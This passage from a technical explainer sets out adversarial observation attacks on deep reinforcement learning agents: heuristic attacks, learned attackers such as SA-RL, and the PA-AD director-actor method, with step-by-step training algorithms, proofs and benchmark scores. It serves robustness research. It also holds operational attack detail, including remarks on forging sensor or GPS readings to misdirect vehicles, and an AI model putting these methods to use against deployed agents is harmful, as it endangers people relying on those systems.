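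The exception for MinBest involves two decisions. Suppose the victim can stop and receive a reward of 0.5, or continue to a second state where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. It continues with probability 0.6 and then picks the better action with probability 0.6. Without discounting, its expected return is 0.56. False observations can shift either probability by up to 0.3.

MinBest lowers both probabilities to 0.3, for a return of $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.44$. But under attack the second state is worth 0.3, less than the 0.5 from stopping. A better attacker gets the victim to go on with probability 0.9 and then attacks its choice in the second state, which lowers the return to $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. MinBest's only solution in this MDP is therefore not optimal.

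In the same MDP, MaxDiff can end up correcting the victim's mistakes, because it maximises only the size of the change in the victim's action probabilities. Under total variation, a shift of 0.3 upwards is as large as one of 0.3 downwards, so the MinBest attack and the optimal attack both maximise the objective. So does raising both probabilities to 0.9, which gives the victim a return of 0.86, well above its return without an attack. Under the Kullback–Leibler version, raising both probabilities is the only one of these three attacks that maximises the objective, because the distance is 0.31 for the upward shift and 0.19 for the downward one.

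Sun and colleagues' example for MaxWorst and MinQ is a choice between two states, each followed by another choice. A comparable case is a car that can take a fast road along a cliff or a slower road inland. The cliff road is worth 6 without an attack and 0 under attack, while the inland road is worth 4.8 and 4.5. Both objectives push the car towards the inland road because its Q value is lower without an attack, even though the attacker could do the most damage on the cliff road.

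Another version of MaxWorst ranks actions by their value under the worst possible policy instead of the victim's own. It can fail within a single step. If three actions give rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the objective is to make the last one as likely as possible, regardless of which of the others becomes less likely. Shifting a probability of 0.1 to it from the action with reward 10 reduces the victim's expected reward by 1, while shifting the same amount from the action with reward 5 reduces it by only 0.5.

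These proofs show that each heuristic can fail, but not that it fails often or by much in a robot task or a video game, since Sun and colleagues chose the rewards to produce a failure. The proofs also cover only the heuristics' objectives. In practice, the search for $\hat{s}$ is approximate and may miss the perturbation that is best under the heuristic's objective. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that RS made Ant and HalfCheetah stop, while a learned attack made them move backwards. This result fits the idea that planning helps, but errors in the RS network or in the gradient search could explain some of the difference.

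### When a heuristic is good enough

Heuristic attacks take little computation. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the victim's network for each observation, and the iterated attacks that Sun and colleagues compared took ten steps. MinBest and MAD need no rewards or practice episodes. The learned Atari attackers in the same study trained for 5 or 10 million frames, depending on the type of victim.

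The attacker may not even need the victim's own network. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and showed them to another that had learned the same game, and in most games the second agent's score still fell considerably. The attack was weaker if the two agents came from different training algorithms. (Someone has to train the substitute agent, so this saves queries to the victim rather than training.)

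MinQ is also optimal if its Q function and search are exact and the attacker can cause the same further loss from every possible next state. The correction to the Q values is then the same for every action, so their order does not change. This condition may nearly hold in a game like Pong, where a missed ball loses one point and play restarts from a similar position. It is less likely to hold for a walking robot, since a robot that is already off balance is presumably easier to topple.

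For some victims, the attacker doesn't need the Q function either. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) proves that if the victim's policy is optimal and its probabilities are a softmax of its Q values, the policy alone is enough to find the worst one-step perturbation. This works because the least likely action then also has the lowest Q value. Trained networks satisfy this condition only roughly. The result also covers only one step, so it has the same weakness as MinQ.

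In some of Sun and colleagues' Atari results, hand-designed and learned attacks nearly tie. In Seaquest, MinBest with momentum reduced a DQN agent's score to 2337, and their best learned attack reduced it to 2304. Both attacks may be close to the worst case, or both may miss it by a similar margin, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

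## How is an attacker trained end to end, and how much stronger is it?

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tries perturbations, collects the rewards that follow (sometimes many steps later) and repeats what worked, so it doesn't need a hand-chosen objective. In an end-to-end attack, a single network takes the true state as input and outputs the perturbation itself.

### The first learned attackers

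In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained such a network to redirect a victim rather than simply make it fail. A thief might similarly feed a delivery vehicle false sensor readings until it drives to his address. The paper's victims were DQN agents that played Pong almost perfectly. The attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side of the screen, wherever the opponent's bat was.

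They placed a perturbation network $g$ in front of the frozen victim, so that the victim's Q network received $x + g(x)$ instead of the image $x$. They then trained the two networks as a single DQN on the new reward, updating only the parameters of $g$. Each update required backpropagating through the victim's network, so the attacker needed white-box access during training. After training, $g$ could compute a perturbation in a single forward pass.

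The budget limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to about 2.8. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 28,224 numbers in the input, changes each pixel by 0.017, or roughly four steps of brightness. A person could see the perturbation but still play the game.

Tretschk and colleagues trained one attacker for each of eight victims. Over 40,000 frames, an undisturbed victim hit the middle about 100 times while trying to win. Under attack, it hit the middle about as often as agents trained from the start to do so.

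For comparison, they built a two-part attacker. A DQN trained for the new target chose an action, and FGSM computed a perturbation to trigger it. This attacker worked about as well on the five victims they had trained themselves, but did worse on three victims from a public library, where it triggered the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time.

When Tretschk and colleagues raised the budget further, their results became more erratic, and they suspected that training had become unstable. An optimal attacker can't do worse with a larger budget, because it can leave the extra unused. So at least some of these attackers were probably far from optimal.

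A year later, Russo and Proutiere trained attackers to minimize the victim's return. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains two networks. The critic estimates the attacker's return from showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$. The attack network outputs one perturbation per state, and training adjusts that output to raise the critic's estimate. The gradient comes from the critic, which the attacker trains itself, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network. DQN would not have worked, because it needs a separate output for every possible false observation.

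The tasks were small. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole, and in LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land gently. The table shows how much return the victim lost on average at a budget of 0.05.

| Task | Training steps, victim | Training steps, attacker | Loss, gradient attack | Loss, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 40,000 | 40,000 | 14.5% | 49.9% |
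| Cartpole | 22,000 | 40,000 | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 20,000 | 60,000 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 30,000 | 50,000 | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The learned attack beat the gradient attack every time, but the gradient attack was a weakened version of Pattanaik and colleagues' method. That method normally tries several distances along the gradient and keeps the most harmful one. To save time, Russo and Proutiere always moved by the full budget.

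For Pong, a filter reduced each frame to four numbers, the heights of the two bats and the two coordinates of the ball. Using these instead of the image, the attacker learned by DQN which of them to shift by one pixel. After 500 training episodes, the victim's score had fallen from perfect to almost the lowest possible. The attack altered only a few pixels in the newest frame, but designing it required knowing in advance which four numbers mattered.

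### The algorithm, step by step

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots in 2021, using PPO to train the attacker. Later papers usually call their attack SA-RL. It takes the frozen victim $\pi$ and the perturbation set $B(s)$ as inputs and proceeds as follows.

1. Create an attack network $\nu_\phi$ with random parameters $\phi$. It has two hidden layers of 64 units, like the victim's own network.
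2. Start the environment and read the true state $s$.
3. Draw a perturbation $\Delta$ from $\nu_\phi(\cdot|s)$. The draw is random, so the attacker keeps trying variations.
4. Add $\Delta$ to $s$ and clip the sum into $B(s)$, which gives $\hat{s}_i = \min(\max(s_i + \Delta_i,\ s_i - \varepsilon),\ s_i + \varepsilon)$ for every coordinate $i$.
5. Show $\hat{s}$ to the victim, which draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$.
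6. Let the environment carry out $a$ from the true state $s$. It pays the victim $r$ and moves on to $s'$.
7. Store the record $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$.
8. Continue from $s'$ until the batch is full, then update $\phi$ with PPO and collect a new batch.

Suppose the true reading for one of Hopper's joints is 0.40 and the attacker's network outputs a $\Delta$ of 0.20. The budget is 0.075, so clipping reduces the change to 0.075 and the victim sees 0.475. The stored record still contains 0.20, because PPO treats the clipping, like the victim, as part of the environment. Clipping keeps every change within the budget, so the attacker doesn't need the large penalty $C$ that Zhang and colleagues used in the theory.

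The network outputs $\Delta$ rather than $\hat{s}$ because $B(s)$ is usually a tiny region around the true state. A network that output $\hat{s}$ would first have to learn to copy its input to within $\varepsilon$. Until it did, clipping would push nearly every coordinate to the edge of the permitted range.

The update uses the PPO objective with the attacker in place of the agent, so the ratio $\rho$ becomes $\nu_{\text{new}}(\Delta|s)/\nu_{\text{old}}(\Delta|s)$. If the robot earns less than predicted after a certain $\Delta$, the update makes that $\Delta$ more likely in similar states. *ATLA robust RL*, the code by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains the attacker with the same program that trains victim and attacker together, but sets the victim's learning rate to zero.

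### Why the attacker needs no gradients from the victim

PPO adjusts $\phi$ to make profitable episodes more likely. To do that, it has to know how the probability of an episode changes with $\phi$. For an episode $\tau$ with states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and perturbations $\Delta_0, \Delta_1, \dots$, this probability is

$$P_\phi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \nu_\phi(\Delta_t|s_t)\ \hat{p}(s_{t+1}|s_t,\Delta_t)$$

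where $\hat{p}$ is the transition function of the adversary's MDP and includes the clipping, the victim and the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the terms that contain $\phi$ have a slope with respect to $\phi$, so

$$\nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \nu_\phi(\Delta_t|s_t)$$

The attacker's gradient contains no derivative of the victim's policy. Training differentiates only the attacker's network and weights each term by the attacker's reward over the rest of the episode, so the attack would train the same way if the victim were a lookup table or a hand-written program.

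The disadvantage is that the attacker has to learn by trial and error what it could compute directly from a gradient. In Ant, it perturbs 111 numbers on every step and receives a single reward, so it needs many episodes to work out which changes hurt the agent's performance.

An attacker with access to the victim's gradients can use them to speed up its training. In one MountainCar experiment, Russo and Proutiere sometimes replaced the random part of the attacker's exploration with a push towards the victim's least likely action. The victim's average score was −173.6, compared with −163.2 with random exploration, −134.6 under a gradient attack and −103.4 with no attack. The improvement depended heavily on tuning, and the scores varied by 30 or more from episode to episode.

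### Why "optimal" stands in quotation marks

The quotation marks are there because Zhang and colleagues' attack is meant to solve the adversary's MDP exactly but may not. PPO improves the network in small steps, so it may stop at an attack that no small change would improve, even though a very different attack would do more damage. It also learns from a limited number of episodes, and a network of this size may be unable to represent the best attack.

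The victim's expected return under a learned attack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case return. For Hopper, the true worst case is definitely lower, because a later attack in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reduced the same agent's average score to 160 with the same budget, compared with 636 under the earlier attack. Russo and Proutiere changed the title of their 2019 preprint, *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, to the more cautious *Towards Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* for the published version (2021).

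### Scores on undefended robots

For each of the four MuJoCo robots, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 PPO agents without a defence and attacked the one with median robustness. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the attacked agent's score over 50 episodes. RS (Robust Sarsa) was the strongest of the earlier attacks. The snooping attack, by Inkawhich and colleagues, is a black-box method that uses a substitute network, trained here on 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour.

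| Task | No attack | Snooping | RS | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 ± 542 | 2234 ± 1103 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 4472 ± 635 | 2786 ± 962 | 1336 ± 654 | 1086 ± 516 |
| Ant | 5687 ± 758 | 3668 ± 547 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 ± 98 | 1637 ± 843 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 218 |

The learned attack gave the lowest average score on every robot. It beat snooping, the other attack that works without the victim's gradients, by at least 1,598 points. Its lead over RS varied much more between robots. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it lowered the scores by 1,140 and 1,149 points more than RS did, which is 20% and 16% of the undisturbed scores.

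On Hopper and Walker2d, RS had already removed 70% to 75% of the score, and the learned attack removed only another 5% or 6%. The Walker2d result is the weakest of the four. The spread under each attack is more than 500 points. With 50 episodes per attack, the learned attack's lead of 250 points is only about two standard errors, at about 118 points each. The learned attack's score is also the lowest from 100 to 200 trained attackers, while the RS score is the lowest from 30 trained value networks, so the larger search may explain part of this small gap.

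The 158-point lead on Hopper is more reliable because scores under the learned attack hardly vary. Their standard deviation of 9 suggests that the robot failed in almost the same way in every episode.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on undefended victims with an LSTM memory. The learned attack again lowered the score far more than RS on Ant (−513 against 1069) and HalfCheetah (−886 against 2899). On Hopper the two were almost level, at 784 and 811. On Walker2d, RS did more damage, lowering the score to 1259, compared with 1523 for the learned attack. The spreads are around 900 points, so the order could be chance, but if RS really is stronger there, the learned attack cannot be optimal.

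### Why some robots run backwards

RS brought Ant and HalfCheetah more or less to a halt, whereas the learned attack made them travel the wrong way, which pushed their scores below zero. A negative score alone wouldn't prove that a robot had reversed, because the standard versions of both tasks also subtract points for motor effort. However, Zhang and colleagues published images of the runs that show both robots moving backwards.

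The difference may come from the data each attack learns from. RS estimates its Q values from ordinary runs, in which the robot nearly always moves forward. Those runs rarely include the postures of a stopped robot, so its estimates for them may be poor. The learned attacker trains on episodes produced by its own attack. After it has learned to stop the robot, many of its records begin with the robot standing still, and any perturbation that makes the robot step backwards earns a positive reward. Retraining the RS network on episodes recorded under attack would show how much of the gap this explains.

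A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a score of −660 is an average loss of 0.66 per step, compared with a gain of about 7.1 for the undisturbed robot. The attacked robot therefore moves backwards at no more than about a tenth of its normal speed.

Hopper and Walker2d never reached a negative average in these tests, probably because both robots get a bonus for every step they stay upright and the episode ends when they fall. To get a negative total, an attacker would have to keep the robot upright and moving backwards fast enough to cancel the bonus. Knocking it over early is much easier, and leaves it with the small positive score it has earned by then. Ant gets a similar bonus, but it has four legs and can go backwards for a long time without falling.

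### What the attack costs

Training the attacker takes most of the effort. Russo and Proutiere's attackers on the small control tasks needed between one and three times as many steps as their victims. Zhang and colleagues trained their victims for 2 million steps, or 10 million for Ant, but give no step count for the attackers. If an attacker needed 2 million steps against a car that chooses an action ten times a second, training would take about 56 hours of driving, with frequent crashes. In practice, the attacker would have to train in a simulator with a copy of the victim. A developer testing an agent has both, but an outsider may have neither. The value network for RS trains in a few minutes, according to Zhang and colleagues, and learns from ordinary episodes without crashes.

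Once trained, the adversary needs only one forward pass through a small network to attack each observation, which is less computation than even FGSM needs.

The attacker also needs the true state during both training and the attack, because the network computes $\Delta$ from $s$. It needs the victim's reward only in training. Someone who forges GPS signals could therefore learn the attack in a simulator, where the reward is available, and then use it on a real car whose reward is unknown. This would work only as far as the simulator matches the road and the copy matches the victim.

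In principle, each new victim requires a new attacker, because the victim's policy is part of the adversary's MDP. Tretschk and colleagues acknowledge that their network would need retraining whenever the victim changes, but point out that a deployed agent does not change continually.

An attacker trained against one victim may still do some harm to another. Russo and Proutiere tested each of their attackers on three victims, the original and two others that had learned the same task with the same algorithm. They concluded that the attacks carry over well. Their results support this for Cartpole and for MountainCar with continuous actions, where the average loss across all three victims was about the same as the original victim's. In ordinary MountainCar, however, the average was 28.5%, against 49.9% for the original victim. The other two must therefore have lost only about 18% on average,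 not much more than the 14.5% from the gradient attack. The average was also lower in LunarLander, at 11.8% against 17.9% for the original victim.

How much training the attacker needs also depends on how many numbers it has to choose at each step. It chooses 28,224 against an Atari agent, compared with 111 against Ant. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, the end-to-end attack did little more damage to Atari agents than random noise.

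## How can a learned attack scale to image inputs?

The end-to-end attack does badly on Atari games because its network has to output so many numbers. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, it has to output 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers at every step, while an Atari game has at most 18 joystick moves and Pong has only 6. *SEBA* (2025) describes the same problem for simulated robots controlled from camera images.

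With three options for each number in a reading, Hopper's attacker had 177,147 possible readings to compare. For a stack of Atari frames, the number of possible readings has 13,467 digits. An attacker network with 512 units in its last hidden layer would also need about 14.5 million weights in its output layer to produce one number per pixel, compared with 9,216 to produce one number per joystick move.

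Searching through these images is mostly redundant because they can affect the victim in only a few ways. Sun and colleagues avoid this redundancy by learning which effect to aim for and then computing an image to produce it.

### An attack on the image is a change of policy

Let $h$ be the attacker's rule, so that $h(s)$ is the false image it shows in the true state $s$. The victim then draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|h(s))$. Anyone who recorded only the true states and the actions would see an undisturbed agent with a different policy:

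$$\pi_h(\cdot|s) = \pi(\cdot|h(s))$$

The environment responds only to the actions, so the victim's return under attack is the value of the policy $\pi_h$. The attacker can therefore search over action probabilities instead of pixels. With 18 actions, there are 17 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

This also makes the consequences easier to learn, because the effect of a change in the action probabilities on the return depends only on the environment, while the effect of a false image also depends on the victim's network.

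An attacker who alters the victim's actions also replaces $\pi$ with another policy. Observation attacks and action attacks differ only in which policies they can produce, which probably explains why replacing the agent's actions did more damage on McMahan and colleagues' board.

For an observation attack, the reachable policies are

$$\mathcal{B}(\pi) = \{\pi_h : h(s) \in B(s)\ \text{for every state } s\}$$

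In a single state, this set contains every action distribution that the victim's network produces for some permitted image. The attacker chooses separately in each state, so it can combine distributions from different states in any way. A budget of zero leaves only $\pi$, and a larger budget adds policies. If the network's output changes continuously with its input, the set in each state is connected and contains its boundary. The set can still have a very irregular shape, and computing it exactly would require running the network on every permitted image.

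For a problem with two states and three actions, Sun and colleagues sampled 5 million random policies and 100,000 random perturbations of one victim. They plotted each resulting policy as a point whose coordinates were the values of the two states. The full set of policies filled a polygon, and those reachable by perturbing the victim filled a smaller polygon inside it. Training an agent means looking for the upper right corner of the large polygon, where both states have their highest value, while the attacker looks for the lower left corner of the small one. Sun and colleagues conclude that finding an optimal attack is as hard as finding an optimal policy. This is fairly encouraging for an attacker of Atari agents, because reinforcement learning already finds good policies for those games.

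### Why the attacker can push as far as possible

In a given state, draw a line from the victim's own action distribution through another reachable one, and follow it outwards to the last reachable point. A policy lies on the outermost boundary of $\mathcal{B}(\pi)$ if it is at such an end point in every state. Formally, a reachable policy $\pi'$ is on the boundary if there is no state $s$ and no $\theta > 0$ for which the attacker can also reach

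$$\pi'(\cdot|s) + \theta\,\big[\pi'(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\big]$$

Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies on this boundary. Their proof relies on a result from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019). If a policy changes in only one state, and its action probabilities there move along a straight line, then the values of all states rise together, fall together or stay the same along the whole line.

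Dadashi and colleagues use matrix algebra, but we can get the same result by following the agent from one visit to $s$ to the next. Let $x_a$ be the discounted reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in $s$ and before it next returns to $s$. Let $y_a$ be the average discount that applies by the time it returns, which is at most $\gamma$, and zero if it never comes back. Neither number depends on the policy in $s$, so

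$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[x_a + y_a V(s)\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(s) = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,x_a}{1 - \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,y_a}$$

Along a straight line, the top and the bottom of this fraction both change at a constant rate, so the value has the form $(A + B\theta)/(C + D\theta)$, with a denominator that stays positive. Its slope is

$$\frac{BC - AD}{(C + D\theta)^2}$$

The sign of the slope doesn't depend on $\theta$, so $V(s)$ can't rise on one part of the line and fall on another. The value of any other state is a fixed amount plus $V(s)$ times a nonnegative number, so it changes in the same direction as $V(s)$ or stays constant.

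Dadashi and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay for no reward or leave for a reward of 1. If it leaves with probability $\mu$ at each step, its value is $\mu / (1 - \gamma(1-\mu))$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.53 for $\mu = 0.1$, 0.91 for $\mu = 0.5$ and 1 for $\mu = 1$. The value always increases with $\mu$, though far from linearly.

Suppose that an optimal attack stops short of the boundary in one state. If pushing further out raised the victim's return, then moving back towards $\pi(\cdot|s)$ would lower it, and leaving the victim alone in that state would do more damage than the optimal attack, which is impossible. Pushing to the boundary therefore does not weaken the attack. Repeating this step in each state gives an optimal attack on the boundary.

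Changing one state at a time is essential. The victim in the earlier example can stop for a reward of 0.5 or continue to a second choice, where the better action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the probabilities of continuing and of picking the better action rise together from 0 to 1, the return falls from 0.5 to 0.44 at a probability of 0.25, then climbs to 1.

The same victim shows how much work the theorem saves. False observations could shift each of its two probabilities by up to 0.3 from 0.6. With two actions there are only two directions in each state, so the attacker has four attacks to compare:

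| Probability of continuing | Probability of the better action | Victim's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

One of the four must be optimal, and it is the attack that MinBest didn't find. But two of them leave the victim with more than the 0.56 it gets without an attack. A larger perturbation helps the attacker only if its direction harms the victim, and the theorem doesn't identify that direction.

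No equivalent theorem holds for pixels. A network's output can rise and fall many times as an image changes, so the most damaging image may lie well inside the perturbation budget.

The definition of the boundary also omits one case. Suppose the victim blunders with probability 0.6 when it sees the true image, and every other permitted image lowers that probability. The attacker should then leave the image unchanged, but an unchanged distribution never counts as an end point, since adding $\theta$ times zero gives the same distribution. This omission does not affect the attack built on the theorem, because that attack leaves the policy unchanged when no other distribution is reachable in the chosen direction.

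### The director and the actor

That attack is called Policy Adversarial Actor Director, or PA-AD. The director is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It takes the true state as input and outputs a direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. The actor is an optimization procedure that searches for a permitted image that pushes them in that direction, and it involves no learning.

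For a victim with $|A|$ actions that draws its action at random from $\pi$, the director chooses from

$$D = \Big\{d \in [-1,1]^{|A|} : \sum_i d_i = 0\Big\}$$

The entries sum to zero because any probability taken from one action must be added to the others. Only the direction matters, so (−1, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) are the same instruction.

The actor $g$ then solves

$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\big)^{\!\top} d = \|\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\|d\|$$

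The condition requires the change in the policy to point exactly along $d$. Among the images that satisfy it, the actor picks the one that moves the policy farthest in that direction.

From the director's side, the victim, the environment and the actor together form one decision problem, which Sun and colleagues call the policy adversary MDP. It is the adversary's MDP with $g(d,s)$ in place of the false state:

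$$\hat{p}(s'|s,d) = \sum_a \pi(a|g(d,s))\,p(s'|s,a), \qquad \hat{r}(s,d) = -\sum_a \pi(a|g(d,s)) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

Training repeats the following loop.

1. The director reads the true state $s$ and draws a direction $d$ from its policy $\nu(\cdot|s)$.
2. The actor computes the false image $\hat{s} = g(d,s)$.
3. The victim sees $\hat{s}$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$.
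4. The environment carries out the action from $s$, pays the victim $r$ and moves on to $s'$.
5. The attacker stores the record $(s, d, -r, s')$.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director from the stored records.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for the last step. The director still takes the whole image as input, but its output shrinks from 28,224 numbers to 18 or fewer. Its task is then similar to the victim's, which is to turn a game screen into a few numbers. In the Atari experiments, Sun and colleagues gave the director the same network design as one of their two types of victim.

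Later work doesn't always use the name PA-AD for the two-part method. *CIVA* (2026), on attacks against agents that learn a model of their environment from images, includes PA-AD among its comparisons. But its appendix describes the end-to-end attack, in which a policy outputs the perturbation itself and trains on the negated reward, with no director or actor. A poor result for "PA-AD" in such a comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the two-part method.

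### One step of the attack

Suppose the victim chooses among three actions with probabilities $\pi(\cdot|s) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and the actions have expected returns of 10, 4 and 1 when the attack continues in later states. If the attacker leaves the observation of this state unchanged, the victim's expected return is $6 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 7.3$.

The director outputs $d = (-1, 0.5, 0.5)$, which shifts probability from the best action equally to the other two. One permitted image produces the probabilities (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) and another produces (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), but none moves them further in this direction. The actor therefore returns the image that produces (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the victim's expected return falls to $4 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 5.8$. The victim then samples an action, perhaps the second, and the attacker stores the negative of the resulting reward.

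The direction (−1, 0, 1) looks more harmful because it moves probability straight from the best action to the worst. Each 0.1 of probability moved this way lowers the victim's return by 0.9, compared with 0.75 in the other direction. But if the victim's network limits the actor to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the return falls no lower than 6.4. The director doesn't know in advance which probabilities the actor can reach, so it has to learn from the rewards both how far the actor can go in each direction and how much harm that does.

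### Deterministic victims and continuous actions

A DQN agent has no action probabilities to shift by degrees. Here the director simply names a target action $a^*$, and the actor looks for the image that puts this action furthest ahead of its closest rival:

$$g_D(a^*,s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(a^*|\hat{s}) - \max_{a \ne a^*} \pi(a|\hat{s})\Big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the softmax of the victim's Q values. If the true image gives probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the target is the third action, the margin starts at −0.5. Once the margin is above zero, the victim takes the third action, and widening the margin further doesn't change that.

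The director can name a target action instead of choosing an image without weakening the attack, because two false observations that trigger the same action have the same value to the attacker, as Russo and Proutiere showed. If any permitted image triggers the target action, an actor that searches exactly will find one. If none does, the victim takes some other action, and the director learns from the resulting reward not to name that target.

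Tretschk and colleagues' two-part attacker had trouble triggering its chosen actions on some victims. PA-AD does not need every target to work, because the actor runs during the director's training and the director can learn to avoid targets that fail.

For a robot with continuous motor commands, the director names a target command and the actor finds the reading that brings the victim closest to it:

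$$g(a^*,s) = \arg\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s}) - a^*\|$$

Suppose a car would steer 10 degrees left without an attack, and the permitted readings can make it steer anywhere from 4 to 14 degrees left. If the director chooses 5 degrees right, the actor produces the closest reachable command, 4 degrees left. The director can choose any command, including every reachable one, so with an exact actor this method can again achieve anything that an observation attack could.

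The boundary theorem doesn't apply to commands such as steering angles, because it is about mixtures of actions, and an angle halfway between two others is not a mixture of them. The worst command can therefore lie in the middle of the range. For example, a car might pass a post on one side at 4 degrees and on the other at 14, but hit it at 9. The director therefore has to output a point rather than just a direction.

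Some victims draw their commands from a normal distribution. The simplest attack on such a victim steers the mean of that distribution towards the target. Sun and colleagues also define a version that reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the whole distribution and a narrow one around the target. They didn't need it for their MuJoCo tests, because those victims acted deterministically.

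Robots also benefit less from the smaller search. Hopper has 3 motors and an observation of 11 numbers, and Ant has 8 motors and an observation of 111 numbers. If a victim had more actions than numbers in its observation, the end-to-end attack would have the smaller search.

### The gap between the theorem and the program

Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD, unlike the heuristics, has what they call an optimal formulation, meaning that any director that solves the policy adversary MDP forms an optimal adversary when paired with an exact actor. The end-to-end attack has the same property. The property covers only exact solutions, so an attack that has it can still produce a poor perturbation. Sun and colleagues' implementation departs from the exact solution in three places.

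The first is the actor's search, which takes a single FGSM step instead of solving the actor's problem exactly. This takes little compute, but it searches only the corners of the permitted range and relies on the network being nearly linear within it. For victims that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, Sun and colleagues used 30 smaller steps, because these agents were much harder to push into a different action.

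Undefended Atari agents seem easy to attack. In one test, Sun and colleagues tried to force randomly chosen wrong answers using 100 gradient steps and a budget of 0.005. The attack succeeded every time against a DQN agent for Pong, but only 15% of the time against an image classifier with a similar network. They suggest that training pushes a classifier to separate the right answer from the rest, whereas DQN only has to estimate its Q values accurately, even if the best two are almost equal. But the test used 25 times the budget of their main Pong experiment and a far more thorough search, so it doesn't show how often a single step would force the chosen answer.

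A second departure affects only victims that act at random. The exact condition on the direction is hard to enforce, so the actor maximizes

$$J(\hat{s}) = \|\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\| + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s),\ d\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the change points along $d$ and −1 if it points the opposite way. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, and the actor can then trade direction for distance. In the example above, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores $0.24 + 1 = 1.24$. Suppose another image gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which is further away but slightly off the line. It scores $0.65 + 0.94 = 1.59$, so the actor prefers it, and would do so for any $\lambda$ below about 7.3. The victim's expected return would fall to 4.0, so here the error helps the attacker. With different returns it could just as easily help the victim.

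The search also can't start at the true image, because the policy hasn't changed there, so the change has no direction and the cosine is undefined. The actor has to start from a slightly altered image, but the published pseudocode doesn't specify one.

The director is the third source of error, because its training can stall at a poor attack, just as the end-to-end attacker's can.

The director can partly compensate for the actor's mistakes because it trains on the rewards that the imperfect actor produces. If the instruction (−1, 0.5, 0.5) reliably leads to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the director can learn to give that instruction when that result is useful. The actor's errors become part of the director's environment, as clipping does in the end-to-end attack. But training the director cannot make up for an actor that never produces the best false image.

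### Does a smaller search make up for the errors?

Sun and colleagues think an attacker should accept the small, permanent error of an approximate actor in exchange for a problem it can nearly solve. They argue that deep reinforcement learning rarely finds the best policy in a large problem, so searching over 28,224 numbers is likely to produce a much larger error than using an approximate actor.

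Sun and colleagues' main evidence is that PA-AD did far more damage than the end-to-end attack in Atari games after the same number of training steps. This supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller search. PA-AD also uses the victim's gradients, which the end-to-end attack ignores, and it starts out stronger, because even an untrained director makes the actor push the policy a long way in some direction. They note that PA-AD is initially about as strong as MAD, while the end-to-end attack is initially like random noise.

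Two small experiments give more direct evidence about the approximations. In a problem with two states, where each attack could change the policy in one of them, MinBest, MaxWorst, MAD and PA-AD all reached the boundary, but only PA-AD found the lowest return. The attacks changed the action probabilities directly, so this experiment tested the relaxed objective without any search for an image. In Cartpole, PA-AD and the end-to-end attack converged to the same amount of damage, which suggests that both were close to optimal. But a Cartpole observation has only four numbers, so there are far fewer ways for a single gradient step to go wrong than in an image.

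Sun and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 on two games and two robots and found little change. This result is hard to interpret because the scores without an attack match those of their DQN and PPO victims, which act deterministically, and their objectives for deterministic victims do not contain $\lambda$.

A more informative experiment would train directors with the same budget and number of steps but different actors, one using a single gradient step and the other a much longer search. If the longer search added little damage, the actor's errors would be unimportant. The argument is already fairly strong for deterministic victims, because the actor's objective is exact and only the search for its maximum is approximate.

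### The price of white-box access

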